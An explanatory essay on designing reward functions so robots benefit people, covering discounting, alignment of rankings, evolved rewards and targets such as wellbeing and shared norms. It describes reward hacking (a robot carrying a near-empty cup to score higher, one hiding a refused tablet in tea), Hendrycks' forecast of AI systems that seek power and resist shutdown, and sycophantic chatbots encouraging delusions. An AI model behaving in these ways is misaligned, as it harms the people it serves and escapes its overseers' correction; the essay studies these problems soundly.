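# Designing reward functions for robots so that their behaviour benefits people

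## What is a reward function, and when is it aligned with people?

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning robot a numerical score at each step for what just happened. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Engineers have to define a numerical measure of how well a task has gone, which is often difficult, but they do not have to specify how to do it. A badly chosen reward function can lead a robot to scald someone's hand or block a doorway, so choosing one partly means choosing how the robot will treat people.

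### The learning loop

At each step the robot takes in an observation, chooses an action, and receives a reward for the change that follows. Kober, Bagnell and Peters, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, give the example of a robot returning a table-tennis ball over the net. It observes the position and velocity of the ball and of its own joints. Its actions are motor torques or accelerations. The reward can depend on whether the hit succeeded, with energy use as a secondary criterion. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into motor commands, and learning changes this rule. A trajectory is one full sequence of situations and actions, such as a single stroke.

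Robots rarely observe the whole situation. Sensors are noisy, and as Kober and colleagues note, very different situations can look similar to the learning system. This affects rewards as well as actions, because if a robot computes its reward from its own sensors, the reward cannot account for events that those sensors miss.

One trajectory may produce thousands of rewards. The robot learns to maximise their sum, the return, usually with later rewards counted for less. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write the return of a trajectory τ as

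$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}$$

where r is the reward that follows each step, T marks the last step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ at 1 the return is a plain sum. Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the learning algorithm aims at the expected return, the average over all the trajectories that a policy might produce.

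### A robot that brings a hot drink

In a hypothetical example, a home robot fills a cup with tea in the kitchen and carries it to a person in an armchair. Its designers use one-second time steps and a reward with three terms: 10 points when the person gets the drink, minus 0.05 for every second, and minus 4 if the drink spills. On a careful run, the robot takes 80 seconds and spills nothing. On a hurried run, it takes 40 seconds and spills tea on the carpet at the 30th second.

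| | Careful run (80 s) | Hurried run (40 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Drink delivered | +10 | +10 |
| Time taken | −4 | −2 |
| Drink spilt | 0 | −4 |
| Return, no discount | 6 | 4 |
| Return, γ = 0.99 per second | 1.76 | 2.11 |

Which run scores higher depends on the weights. At 4 points, a spill lowers the score as much as 80 seconds of waiting. Had the designers set it at 1 point, the hurried run would have earned 7 and beaten the careful one. Someone has to judge how much waiting is as bad as a spill, because the physics of tea and carpets doesn't determine it.

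The last row of the table shows that discounting can reverse the ranking even when every reward stays the same. The careful run's delivery comes 40 seconds later, and by then its 10 points have shrunk to about 4.5, against 6.8 for the hurried run. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates the effect for a self-driving car that acts every tenth of a second. With γ at 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its undiscounted value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. If the drink robot acted that often with the same γ, a delivery 80 seconds away would count for about 1/3,000 of its value, and the robot would have almost no reason to set out. Knox advises designers to leave discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, partly because people do not judge outcomes that way. A delivery is such a task, so an undiscounted sum suits the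 drink robot. Engineers may still discount inside the learning algorithm to stabilise learning, but Knox treats that discount factor as separate from the task definition.

### Reward is not value

People often run the reward function together with the value function, which is the robot's learned prediction of future return. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the value of a situation s under a policy π as the expected return of a trajectory that starts from s and follows π:

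$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau)\mid s_0=s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

On the careful run, the reward is −0.05 every second until the handover, but the value rises throughout. It is 6 at the start, 8 at the halfway point, with 40 seconds left, and 9.95 with one second left. The value also depends on the policy. If the robot walks in a way that spills the tea half the time over the second half of the route, the value at the halfway point drops from 8 to 6.

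Designers write the reward function or choose the data from which a program learns it. The robot estimates the value function from experience. If its estimate is poor, more training may help, but no amount of training can correct a wrong reward function, because a better value estimate only predicts the wrong quantity more accurately.

### When a reward function is aligned

All this assumes what Sutton and Barto (2018) call the reward hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. According to this hypothesis, we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Muslimani and colleagues observe that the hypothesis does not address how to find that number for a given task.

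The intended objective is what the designers, or the people affected, want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The person in the armchair wants a reasonably full cup of tea that is still hot, and wants the robot not to step on the cat. The three-term reward covers none of this. It is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the intended objective. A robot can earn a high return from it while failing the person, which is called reward hacking. For example, a robot that carries a nearly empty cup at full speed does not spill and earns 8, more than either run in the table.

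Some of the gap is unavoidable. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) point out that nobody can directly measure objectives such as a passenger's discomfort or a person's happiness. Designers have to use outcomes they can measure instead, such as the length of a trip in seconds. Shi and Knox's proposed method combines these outcomes in a weighted sum, which is also the form of the drink robot's reward.

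A reward function, together with its discount factor, ranks trajectories by their returns. By the usual standard, a proxy is good enough if it is human-aligned, meaning that it ranks trajectories in the same order as the people whose judgement is to count. Designers can apply this standard before any robot has learned anything by writing down a few trajectories, computing their returns and comparing the two rankings. Agreement can also be partial, and Muslimani and colleagues measure it on a scale from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

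By this standard, the scale of the rewards does not matter, because doubling every reward doubles every return and keeps the trajectories in the same order. Adding a constant to every reward can change the order when trajectories differ in length, as Knox warns. For example, adding 0.1 to the drink robot's reward at every step turns the penalty of 0.05 for each second into a gain of 0.05. The robot's return then increases the longer it stays in the hallway.

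A reward function that ranks single trajectories correctly can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy usually produces a range of outcomes. Muslimani and colleagues take a driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50, an order almost everyone would accept. A policy that completes the trip safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Knox uses the same numbers and marks this result as a mismatch with the human ordering. To rank staying parked above this policy, the designer would have to set the return of a crash below −90, a threshold that cannot be worked out from the order of the three outcomes alone.

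### Knox's gridworld

A reward can also fail the standard while looking like sound advice. Knox shows this on a gridworld, a board of cells on which a simulated agent (the learner) moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. The agent's purpose is to reach a goal cell in the least time on average, from any starting cell. The run ends at the goal, and rewards are not discounted. A reward of −1 for every step is aligned with this purpose because the return is the negative of the number of steps, so a higher return means a quicker arrival.

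Suppose instead that a step towards the goal earns 0 and any other step earns −1. The return is now minus the number of wrong steps, so an agent that maximises it minimises wrong steps. The return no longer measures time, so faultless walks of 2 cells and 20 cells both earn 0.

If the designer has labelled the steps correctly, the best policy is the same under both rewards, because a route without wrong steps is also a shortest route. The two rewards disagree about how to rank suboptimal trajectories. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, three bumps delay it by three steps and lose it 3 points. Two steps in the wrong direction delay it by four steps, since it has to walk each of them back, but lose it only 2 points, so the slower trajectory earns the higher return.

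A more serious problem is that the reward assumes the designer knows the best route. Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer misunderstood which actions lead to it. For example, a designer might know of a 12-step route, label its steps as the ones towards the goal, and overlook an 8-step route through another door. The long route would then earn 0 and the short one −8. With a reward of −1 for every step, they would earn −12 and −8, and the agent could find the shorter route itself. Giving 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other is worse still, because an agent can step away and back for ever, collecting a point on each return, and never finish.

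In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) state the lesson as a rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The drink robot's three terms follow this rule because they measure outcomes. A bonus for keeping to the middle of the corridor would instead reward the designers' guess about how to achieve those outcomes, and the guess would be wrong whenever a suitcase blocked the way.

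### Where rewards enter robotics now

Today's commercial and laboratory robots seldom learn everything from reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as one of many techniques, along with motion planning, optimal control and imitation learning, and describes robots as networks of components that run at different speeds. The numbers that define what counts as good enter such a system at several points.

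Engineers often train a policy in simulation before they put it on a machine, because trials on a physical robot are costly and hard to repeat. Kober and colleagues describe these difficulties, but they add that simulation alone is not usually enough, because small errors in a model can build up into quite different behaviour. Another advantage of simulation is that rewards are easy to compute. The simulator holds the exact position of the cup and the amount of liquid in it, whereas in a real living room something has to detect a stain on a patterned carpet.

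Other robots first learn by imitating recordings of people doing the task. Developers can use this method to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Kober and colleagues explain that errors compound in imitation, because each mistake takes the robot into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Imitation also gives the robot no measure by which to improve on its teachers. Further training with a reward can supply one, even if the reward is only 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot then learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones.

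A planner may involve no learning. It compares possible movements and selects the one with the lowest cost, sometimes many times a second. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that replans its path about ten times a second. The cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so Knox and colleagues treat the design of the two as a single problem. If the drink robot's planner assigns a cost of 0.05 to each second and 4 to a spill, it balances speed against spills in the same way as the learned policy did.

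So changing the technique does not remove the need for someone to judge what matters and how much. The definition of alignment does not supply that judgement either, because it does not specify whose ranking the reward should match. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers, regulators and the wider society among those with a stake in how a car drives, and add that the weight due to each differs with the context. Fewer people have a stake in the drink robot, but they can disagree too. The person in the armchair may want his tea at once and scalding, while a daughter who worries about his unsteady hands would prefer it cooler and delivered more slowly. A reward function can match either ranking perfectly, but even a perfect match with his would not establish that the robot benefits him.

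A person also doesn't have to write the reward's numbers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests two other ways for a stakeholder to specify a reward. The stakeholder can give preferences, which the experiments simulate, or describe the task's aims in writing, which a language model uses to make the comparisons for them. This leaves open who or what should supply the numbers if the robot's behaviour is to benefit people.

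## Can a robot's reward come from something like evolution?

Animals learn from reward signals that no designer wrote. Sugar tastes good and burns hurt because, over many generations, animals that responded this way left more offspring. If robots could acquire reward functions by a similar process, nobody would have to decide how many points a robot should lose for spilling a cup of tea. Researchers have defined such a process precisely and run it in simulation, where it finds reward functions that work better than the obvious ones. However, the process needs some measure of which lifetimes went well. Survival and reproduction provide that measure for animals, but there is no equivalent for robots that should benefit people.

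### The optimal-reward framework

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, a learner spends its lifetime in one environment, looking for a policy that earns a high return from a fixed reward function. The outer search tests different reward functions and keeps the one whose learners score highest on a fitness function. The fitness function scores whole lifetimes, and in nature it corresponds to reproductive success.

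A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the outer search as a formula:

$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(\mathcal{E})}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

A is the learner, including its learning algorithm and settings. $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use, and $r_A$ is one of them. E is an environment, drawn according to the probabilities P from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments in which the learner should do well. The expression $\langle A(r_A),E\rangle$ stands for the learner living in E and learning from $r_A$. This produces a history h, which contains everything the learner observed and did in its life. The fitness function F turns the history into a single number. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs take averages, one over environments and the other over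 the chance events within a lifetime. The arg max selects the reward function with the highest average, which is the optimal reward function $r_A^{*}$.

The learner tries to maximise its reward, not F. One reward function in the set copies F, for example by giving one point for each offspring if F counts offspring. Singh and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward. The optimal reward function can't do worse on average than the fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward is in the set being searched. The experiments tested whether another reward function could do better.

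### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues put a simulated learner in a 6 by 6 grid. Barriers with gaps in them divided the grid into four 3 by 3 rooms. Two of the grid's four corners each held a box for the learner's whole life. The learner could move in four directions, open a box or eat.

A closed box contained food. When the learner opened it, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escaped. The learner therefore had to eat on the step right after opening the box. At each step, an open box had a 0.1 probability of closing, with food inside again. A meal added 1 to the learner's fitness and left it satiated for one step before it became hungry again.

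The reward could depend on the learner's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on the learner's location. This left seven possible situations, and Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, each assigning every situation a number between −1 and 1. They averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments. In the constant condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food during the first half, so no reward function could raise fitness above zero before step 10,000.

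The table shows the best reward functions found next to the best fitness-based ones, which can depend only on whether the agent has just eaten.

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
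| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function favoured opening boxes as well as eating. In the constant condition, the half-open state earned a positive reward. In the step condition, its reward was −0.01, but other hungry states had a reward of −0.05, so opening a box was still the better choice. The learner therefore "played" with the boxes for 10,000 steps without getting any food. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. A learner with the fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes led to food.

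Rewarding the learner for opening boxes helps because its lifetime is short. To eat once, it has to find a box, open it and eat on the next step, and it will rarely do all this by chance. A reward for opening comes earlier and more often. Singh and colleagues note that with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable algorithm, a simple reward for eating would also lead to the best policy, so the extra reward makes up for the learner's limitations.

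Learners with the best reward function also got more food by going back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Learners with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Learners with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even longer, but ate less because they didn't stop to eat.

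In a second experiment, the fitness-based reward did much worse. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could detect only from the same square. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds with the best reward function ate about 409. The best function mainly rewarded the bird for doing things it had not done recently. The birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because they planned as if they could observe everything relevant.

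These results don't necessarily contradict the advice of Knox and colleagues to reward outcomes and not ways of achieving them, because the search checked each bonus against fitness in many environments before keeping it. A designer who adds a bonus for staying in the middle of the corridor usually has no such check.

### From animal fitness to human benefit

Nothing in the formula restricts F to biology. If F measured how much good a robot did for people over its working life, the outer search would look for the reward function that does the most good. The case against leaving this to something like evolution has four premises:

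1. Survival and reproduction score animals without anyone defining them, but nothing in the world scores robots on human benefit.
2. Selecting robots for their own persistence selects for something other than human benefit.
3. Selection is slow, and it learns from failed lifetimes.
4. Evolved creatures pursue proxies for fitness, such as sweetness and sex, and not fitness itself.

### Who or what does the selecting?

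Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a single criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce, was enough to produce flight, vision and hearing without a separate target for each. They attribute the objectives of artificial learners to engineers' decisions. The boxes experiment fits this description, since Singh and colleagues chose food eaten as a stand-in for reproductive success. An animal that starves leaves no more offspring, even if no one has a theory of fitness, but a robot that scalds someone's hand keeps working until someone notices the burn, judges that the robot was at fault and switches it off.

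One answer is that people already subject robots to something like evolution, because buyers return bad robots and manufacturers drop models that don't sell. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that technologies undergo selection for usefulness, meaning how well they satisfy their users' preferences. This selection happens without anyone having to write down a definition of benefit.

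Market selection can only act on what buyers notice and care about. If a daughter buys the drink robot for her father, her satisfaction affects sales most directly, his affects them through her, and a neighbour who trips over the robot in the stairwell hardly affects them. Harm that takes years to appear may come too late to affect sales. User satisfaction is also itself a proxy for benefit. Heylighen gives the example of chatbots, which tend to become sycophantic when they are selected for pleasing users, and cites cases in which they encouraged people's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

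Designers could do the selecting instead, testing many reward functions and keeping the ones whose robots helped people most. This search could save them from setting the reward for each step, but they would still have to decide what a good outcome is and write F themselves to score how much each robot helped.

### Would selection make robots selfish?

If robots competed to persist and spread, the outer search would favour whatever helped them do that. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks AI development could come to work this way. He expects competition to push companies and militaries to adopt the most effective systems and cut back on oversight. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second would tend to win. Over many generations, systems that gain power and resist being switched off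 would spread. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because they would pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He argues that they would outcompete any more altruistic systems that some developers might build.

Heylighen rejects this picture, at least for language models. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection gave them drives to do so, along with a tendency to compete for resources and rank. A language model relies on a data centre's staff and equipment to keep it running, and its energy supply plays no part in its decisions. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning to evolution because both work by trial and error, but he thinks they select for different things. Citing Boudry and Friederich (2025), he argues that nothing in the selection or training of current AI would produce a desire for power. Animal breeding is a useful comparison for this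 side, since breeders have long selected animals for traits that serve people.

Hendrycks and Heylighen agree that selection shapes behaviour but disagree about what will do the selecting. Heylighen's description fits better if users can compare robots, see the harm they do and refuse the bad ones. Hendrycks's fits better if companies gain by weakening limits that customers can't inspect. Both processes could operate in the same market, and neither selects directly for benefit to people. Hendrycks's argument is a forecast about competition, illustrated with hypothetical scenarios, so it does not show that robots must become selfish.

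Another experiment suggests that selection for usefulness could still produce some self-maintenance. Singh and colleagues placed food in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating increased fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for being thirsty. Fitness peaked when the penalty was about 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, learners drank so often that they ate too little.

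A home robot that runs out of power can't deliver tea, so a search that scored robots only on their usefulness might find a reward function that rewards a full battery, even though no buyer asked for a robot that looks after itself. Going to a charger is harmless in itself and far from the power-seeking that Hendrycks describes. But if the reward for charging were too high, the robot might leave a fallen person to go and recharge. The search would select against this only if such falls happened during it and the robot's response affected its score.

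### The cost in failed lifetimes

Evolution selects against a bad reward function when the animals that have it die early or leave few offspring. Copying this with physical robots would take a very long time. The world in the boxes experiment had only two boxes and nobody who could be injured, yet the constant condition needed 54,000 × 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each, or about 108 billion steps, not counting repeats to tune the learning algorithm. At one step per second, a single robot would need about 3,400 years.

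Evolving rewards takes far fewer resources in simulation. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated a population of creatures that gained energy from food and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Creatures with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each creature inherited two numbers from its parent, with small random changes, which set its rewards for eating and moving. The numbers started near zero, and each creature used its rewards to learn during its life through reinforcement learning. One run covered 300 to 400 generations and took 10 to 12 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

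Selection in this simulation came from births and deaths, not from a fitness function that ranked the creatures. The reward for food became positive in almost all surviving creatures. The reward for moving was less predictable. In three of the five runs it became slightly negative, which saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, even though this can make experienced creatures waste energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the positive reward helped newborns explore before they had found any food.

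So evolution in a computer can find a sensible reward without anyone writing it. But the researchers chose what the reward could depend on, and they tuned the birth and death rates to keep the population at about 130 to 150. They also chose energy requirements that let the creatures survive. When they doubled the energy needed to move, all ten trial populations died out. Evolution also slowed when life was easy, because rewards improve only when poor ones cause some creatures to fail. In a smaller world with plentiful food, the reward for food rarely became large, probably because creatures with poor rewards survived anyway.

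Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, used inheritance to speed up the correction. His simulated creatures earned rewards for activities such as eating, reproducing and collecting coins. Each mother compared the total reward she had earned from each source with an inherited expectation. Her offspring received a higher reward for that source if she had earned more than expected, and a lower one if she had earned less. Coins were useless, but collecting them took time. Bailey steadily increased the supply of coins to see whether the creatures would collect them until they starved.

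With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out. Those that kept learning lasted longer, but learning could only make them better at pursuing a reward that was killing them. When mothers could pass on changed rewards and the creatures' bodies did not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived. The reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. In another test, where coins provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to its maximum of 1 and the reward for ordinary food fell.

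This is the most encouraging result for evolved rewards, because the creatures corrected a reward that had become harmful without anyone stepping in. But they started with rewards that Bailey had chosen by trial and error, and he kept the penalty for pain fixed as a reference point for the others. The correction also failed when coins became a strong poison and the supply rose quickly, and all 12 populations died out.

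For a home robot, the simulation would need to include people as well as cups and carpets. It would have to predict how a frail man reacts to a machine behind him, which is hard to get right. It would also have to predict whether the robot makes him better off, and that requires a measure of benefit, which is the missing fitness function and doesn't come from faster computers.

### Evolved creatures pursue proxies

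Even if someone found a good measure of human benefit and ran the outer search with it, the robots would not necessarily aim at human benefit. Singh and colleagues point out that sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but that both only predict success. They also cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who found in an economic analysis that a creature with a complete understanding of the world would do best by trying only to maximise its number of descendants, while a creature without this understanding does better if it also values steps along the way, such as eating and having sex.

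Heylighen describes built-in preferences, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, as stand-ins for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. The stand-in can fail, for instance when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Similarly, if people in the test homes do well when they smile and finish their drinks, a search over reward functions for a home robot might select one that rewards smiles and empty cups. That reward would work in the test homes but could fail in a home where someone smiles out of politeness or should be drinking less.

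Heylighen partly defends proxies. Natural selection removes organisms that systematically make fatal mistakes, and over time it has added preferences that correct the early, crude ones. An animal's values are therefore a layered system with many checks, unlike a single test score. Robot designers could likewise combine many imperfect signals. People's social drives also suggest that reward functions can favour concern for others. But natural selection made its corrections over an enormous number of lives, and it corrected errors that reduced fitness, so errors that only made animals miserable could remain.

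### Measured outcomes in place of fitness

In 2025, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed another way of getting rewards from the world, in which AI agents would learn from the measured consequences of their actions and rely less on people's advance judgements of what is good. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), the available signals include costs, error rates, health measurements, profit and exam results. An agent could build its reward function from these and adapt it as users gave feedback. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* suggests that resting heart rate could be one signal for a user who wants to get fit. People could still give feedback, but on the results of an action, such as how a cake tastes or how they feel after a workout.

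This would give the agent information during its life, so nobody would have to wait for whole populations to fail, as happens in evolution. Measurements can also show that a confident expert was wrong. If a home robot's exercise plan looks sensible but makes someone weaker, a record of their strength may reveal it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that choosing flexibly among signals doesn't help if none of them is good. Suppose one home robot fetches everything for a man in his armchair, while another encourages him to walk to the kitchen and stays beside him. The signals are waiting time, drinks delivered, recorded falls and the rating he gives each evening. The first robot might do better on all four while he gradually loses the strength to walk. Then, even if the second robot is better for him, no positive weighting of these signals will rank it first.

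Adding a measure of leg strength would solve this problem, and user feedback might prompt someone to add it. Silver and Sutton's proposal allows for such revisions, which makes it better than fixing the signals permanently. But someone has to recognise that walking matters, and the man may not complain until he has already lost much of his strength. His feedback can also mislead, because he may prefer being waited on now and regret it in a year.

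TechTalks also quotes an earlier paper, from 2021, in which Silver and others suggested that maximising even one reward signal in a complex environment might produce broad intelligence. This claim is about ability, so if it is right, a robot could become very capable by pursuing a signal that has little to do with anyone's welfare.

### Rewards have so far come from people

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) says that rewards come from humans in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, and he invites readers to correct him. Even in Go, where the reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, someone had to choose a version of the rules that a computer could score. In the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, people decided that keeping the pole upright was good and wrote a reward for it.

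Simulations of evolving rewards come closest to producing rewards without human design. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated creatures evolved reward values that nobody had assigned, but people had decided what could earn a reward and what the creatures needed to survive. Similarly, engineers who use a language model to search for better reward functions still have to supply the score for judging them.

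Mathewson thinks evolving rewards could work, although it might take a long time. He points out that humans would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or meaningful. He therefore wants better ways to turn people's judgements into rewards, though he acknowledges that people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. He also sees a problem in that rewards have mostly come from researchers and experts in the task, who may not be the people who have to live with the result.

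## What counts as behaviour that benefits people?

People who supply a robot's rewards need some idea of what they are rewarding. Benefiting someone could mean doing what he asks, or making his life go better whether he asks or not. A robot that does one can fail at the other. Philosophers have also proposed several targets between these two.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets for an AI system that serves one person. For a home robot, they are:

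1. Instructions: the robot does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means by the instruction.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what his behaviour shows that he prefers.
4. Informed preferences: it does what he would want if he were rational and informed.
5. Interests or wellbeing: it does what is objectively best for him.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

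A robot that followed instructions literally would give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. If someone tells a robot to bring tea as fast as possible, they still expect it to avoid the cat. A robot that acts on intentions would do so. But people sometimes intend harm or have their facts wrong, and a robot will face situations about which nobody has formed an intention.

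A robot that watches someone all day gathers plenty of evidence about their revealed preferences, the ones their choices show. Gabriel doubts that these should carry much authority. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and ordinary behaviour reveals little about what people would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them and want to control how others live. They lower their hopes to fit their circumstances too, so a man who has been lonely for years might never ask the robot to ring a friend.

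Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but a well-informed, clear-headed person can still want to hurt himself or someone else. Designers also can't observe these preferences directly, so they have to estimate what a person would choose if he were well informed and reasoning clearly.

A robot that aimed at its owner's wellbeing would not help him harm himself. Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on the main elements of wellbeing, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy. However, a robot that stole the neighbours' parcels might serve its owner's interests, and the theft would still be wrong. Gabriel therefore prefers that the robot follow values, meaning principles that can let people direct it within limits, such as a ban on harming others.

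Some critics find "values" too vague to put into practice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines them more narrowly as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that only serve some further end. Researchers can then ask people about choices they have actually made. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would align AI with norms for its particular role, which the people affected negotiate and agree on, rather than with morality in general. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a home assistant would meet the standards of a good assistant. Below, "shared norms" means norms of this kind.

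### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers mainly defend three accounts of wellbeing. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* summarises one such list, which includes happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities.

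Suppose a man dislikes his walking exercises and would rather watch television. On an objective-list theory, keeping his ability to walk can benefit him anyway. A hedonist would recommend the exercises only if they later spared him enough pain or allowed him enough pleasure. On a desire-satisfaction theory, the benefit depends on whether he wants to stay independent more than he wants to watch television.

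### Could the target be the brain's own reward?

Butlin considers a more direct option. If the human brain also learns from rewards, a robot could try to give people lives that score highly on their own reward functions. Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact score positively, while injury and illness score negatively. People have to learn to value ice cream, books or a particular friend.

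An advantage of this reward function is that it is more fundamental than a person's other values, which they have learned from it and which depend on their circumstances. A high-reward life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but it would include some of both if, as some researchers think, progress in learning is itself rewarding.

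Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. The brain generates its reward signals internally, so stimulating it directly might produce a life with high reward and little else. If reward is the same as pleasure, people could also get high reward in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that simulates whatever experiences they like. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. The brain also seems to use several learning systems, possibly with different reward functions, so there may be no single function to find. And if evolution shaped these rewards as proxies for reproductive success, they don't measure how good a life is. The rewards are at best one source of evidence about what people need.

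### Three cases where the targets disagree

If someone asks a robot for tea, bringing it usually does well on all six targets. Three hypothetical cases are harder. In the first, a man who has drunk three whiskies orders a fourth from his home robot. In the second, the same man refuses a tablet, and his daughter tells the robot to give it to him anyway, perhaps in his tea. In the third, the robot's camera records a guest who objects to being recorded, but the owner wants the recordings for security.

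| Target | Fourth whisky | Refused tablet | Filmed guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Pour it | Depends whose instructions count | Film |
| Expressed intentions | Pour it, unless he meant an earlier limit to hold | Depends whose intentions count | Film for security only |
| Revealed preferences | Pour it if he usually has four | Depends whether he usually takes it | Film |
| Informed preferences | Depends what he would want if he knew the risks | Depends whether he has misunderstood what it does | Film, unless the owner would regret upsetting the guest |
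| Wellbeing | Probably discourage him | Probably encourage him to take it | Film if it makes the owner safer |
| Shared norms | Depends on the robot's role | Respect an informed refusal | Ask the guest or stop filming |

The robot could pour the whisky the man ordered, refuse, or remind him how many he has had and pour it if he still wants it. If benefiting him means following his instructions, the ranking from best to worst is pour, remind, refuse. If it means protecting his wellbeing and whisky is endangering his health, the ranking might be the reverse, although reminding him could come first if his autonomy matters enough. A reward function can match only one of these rankings. Shared norms don't provide a ranking until the designers choose the robot's role, because people expect different things of a barman and a nurse.

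Wellbeing and shared norms can conflict over the tablet even if everyone agrees that the medicine works. Health-care norms commonly let adults refuse treatment if they understand the consequences. A robot that only counts swallowed tablets can't tell whether the man understands them, and it would earn full reward for hiding the tablet in his tea. If he refused because he mistook it for a sleeping pill, explaining what it is would serve him better.

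### Beneficial to whom?

Gabriel defines the targets mainly for one person and one AI system. A robot that aims at its owner's preferences or wellbeing therefore considers a guest only as far as the owner does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and wellbeing of others. For the home robot, these others might include the daughter who bought it, the guest, and a care worker whom its camera records at work every morning.

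Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) warn in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* that the reward function leaves out burdens that fall outside the designers' definition of the task. The choice of sensors can also shift burdens onto other people. In their example, an autonomous vehicle that senses only the road surface leaves pedestrians to look after their own safety. Similarly, a home robot that detected furniture but not people would leave a care worker to keep out of its way.

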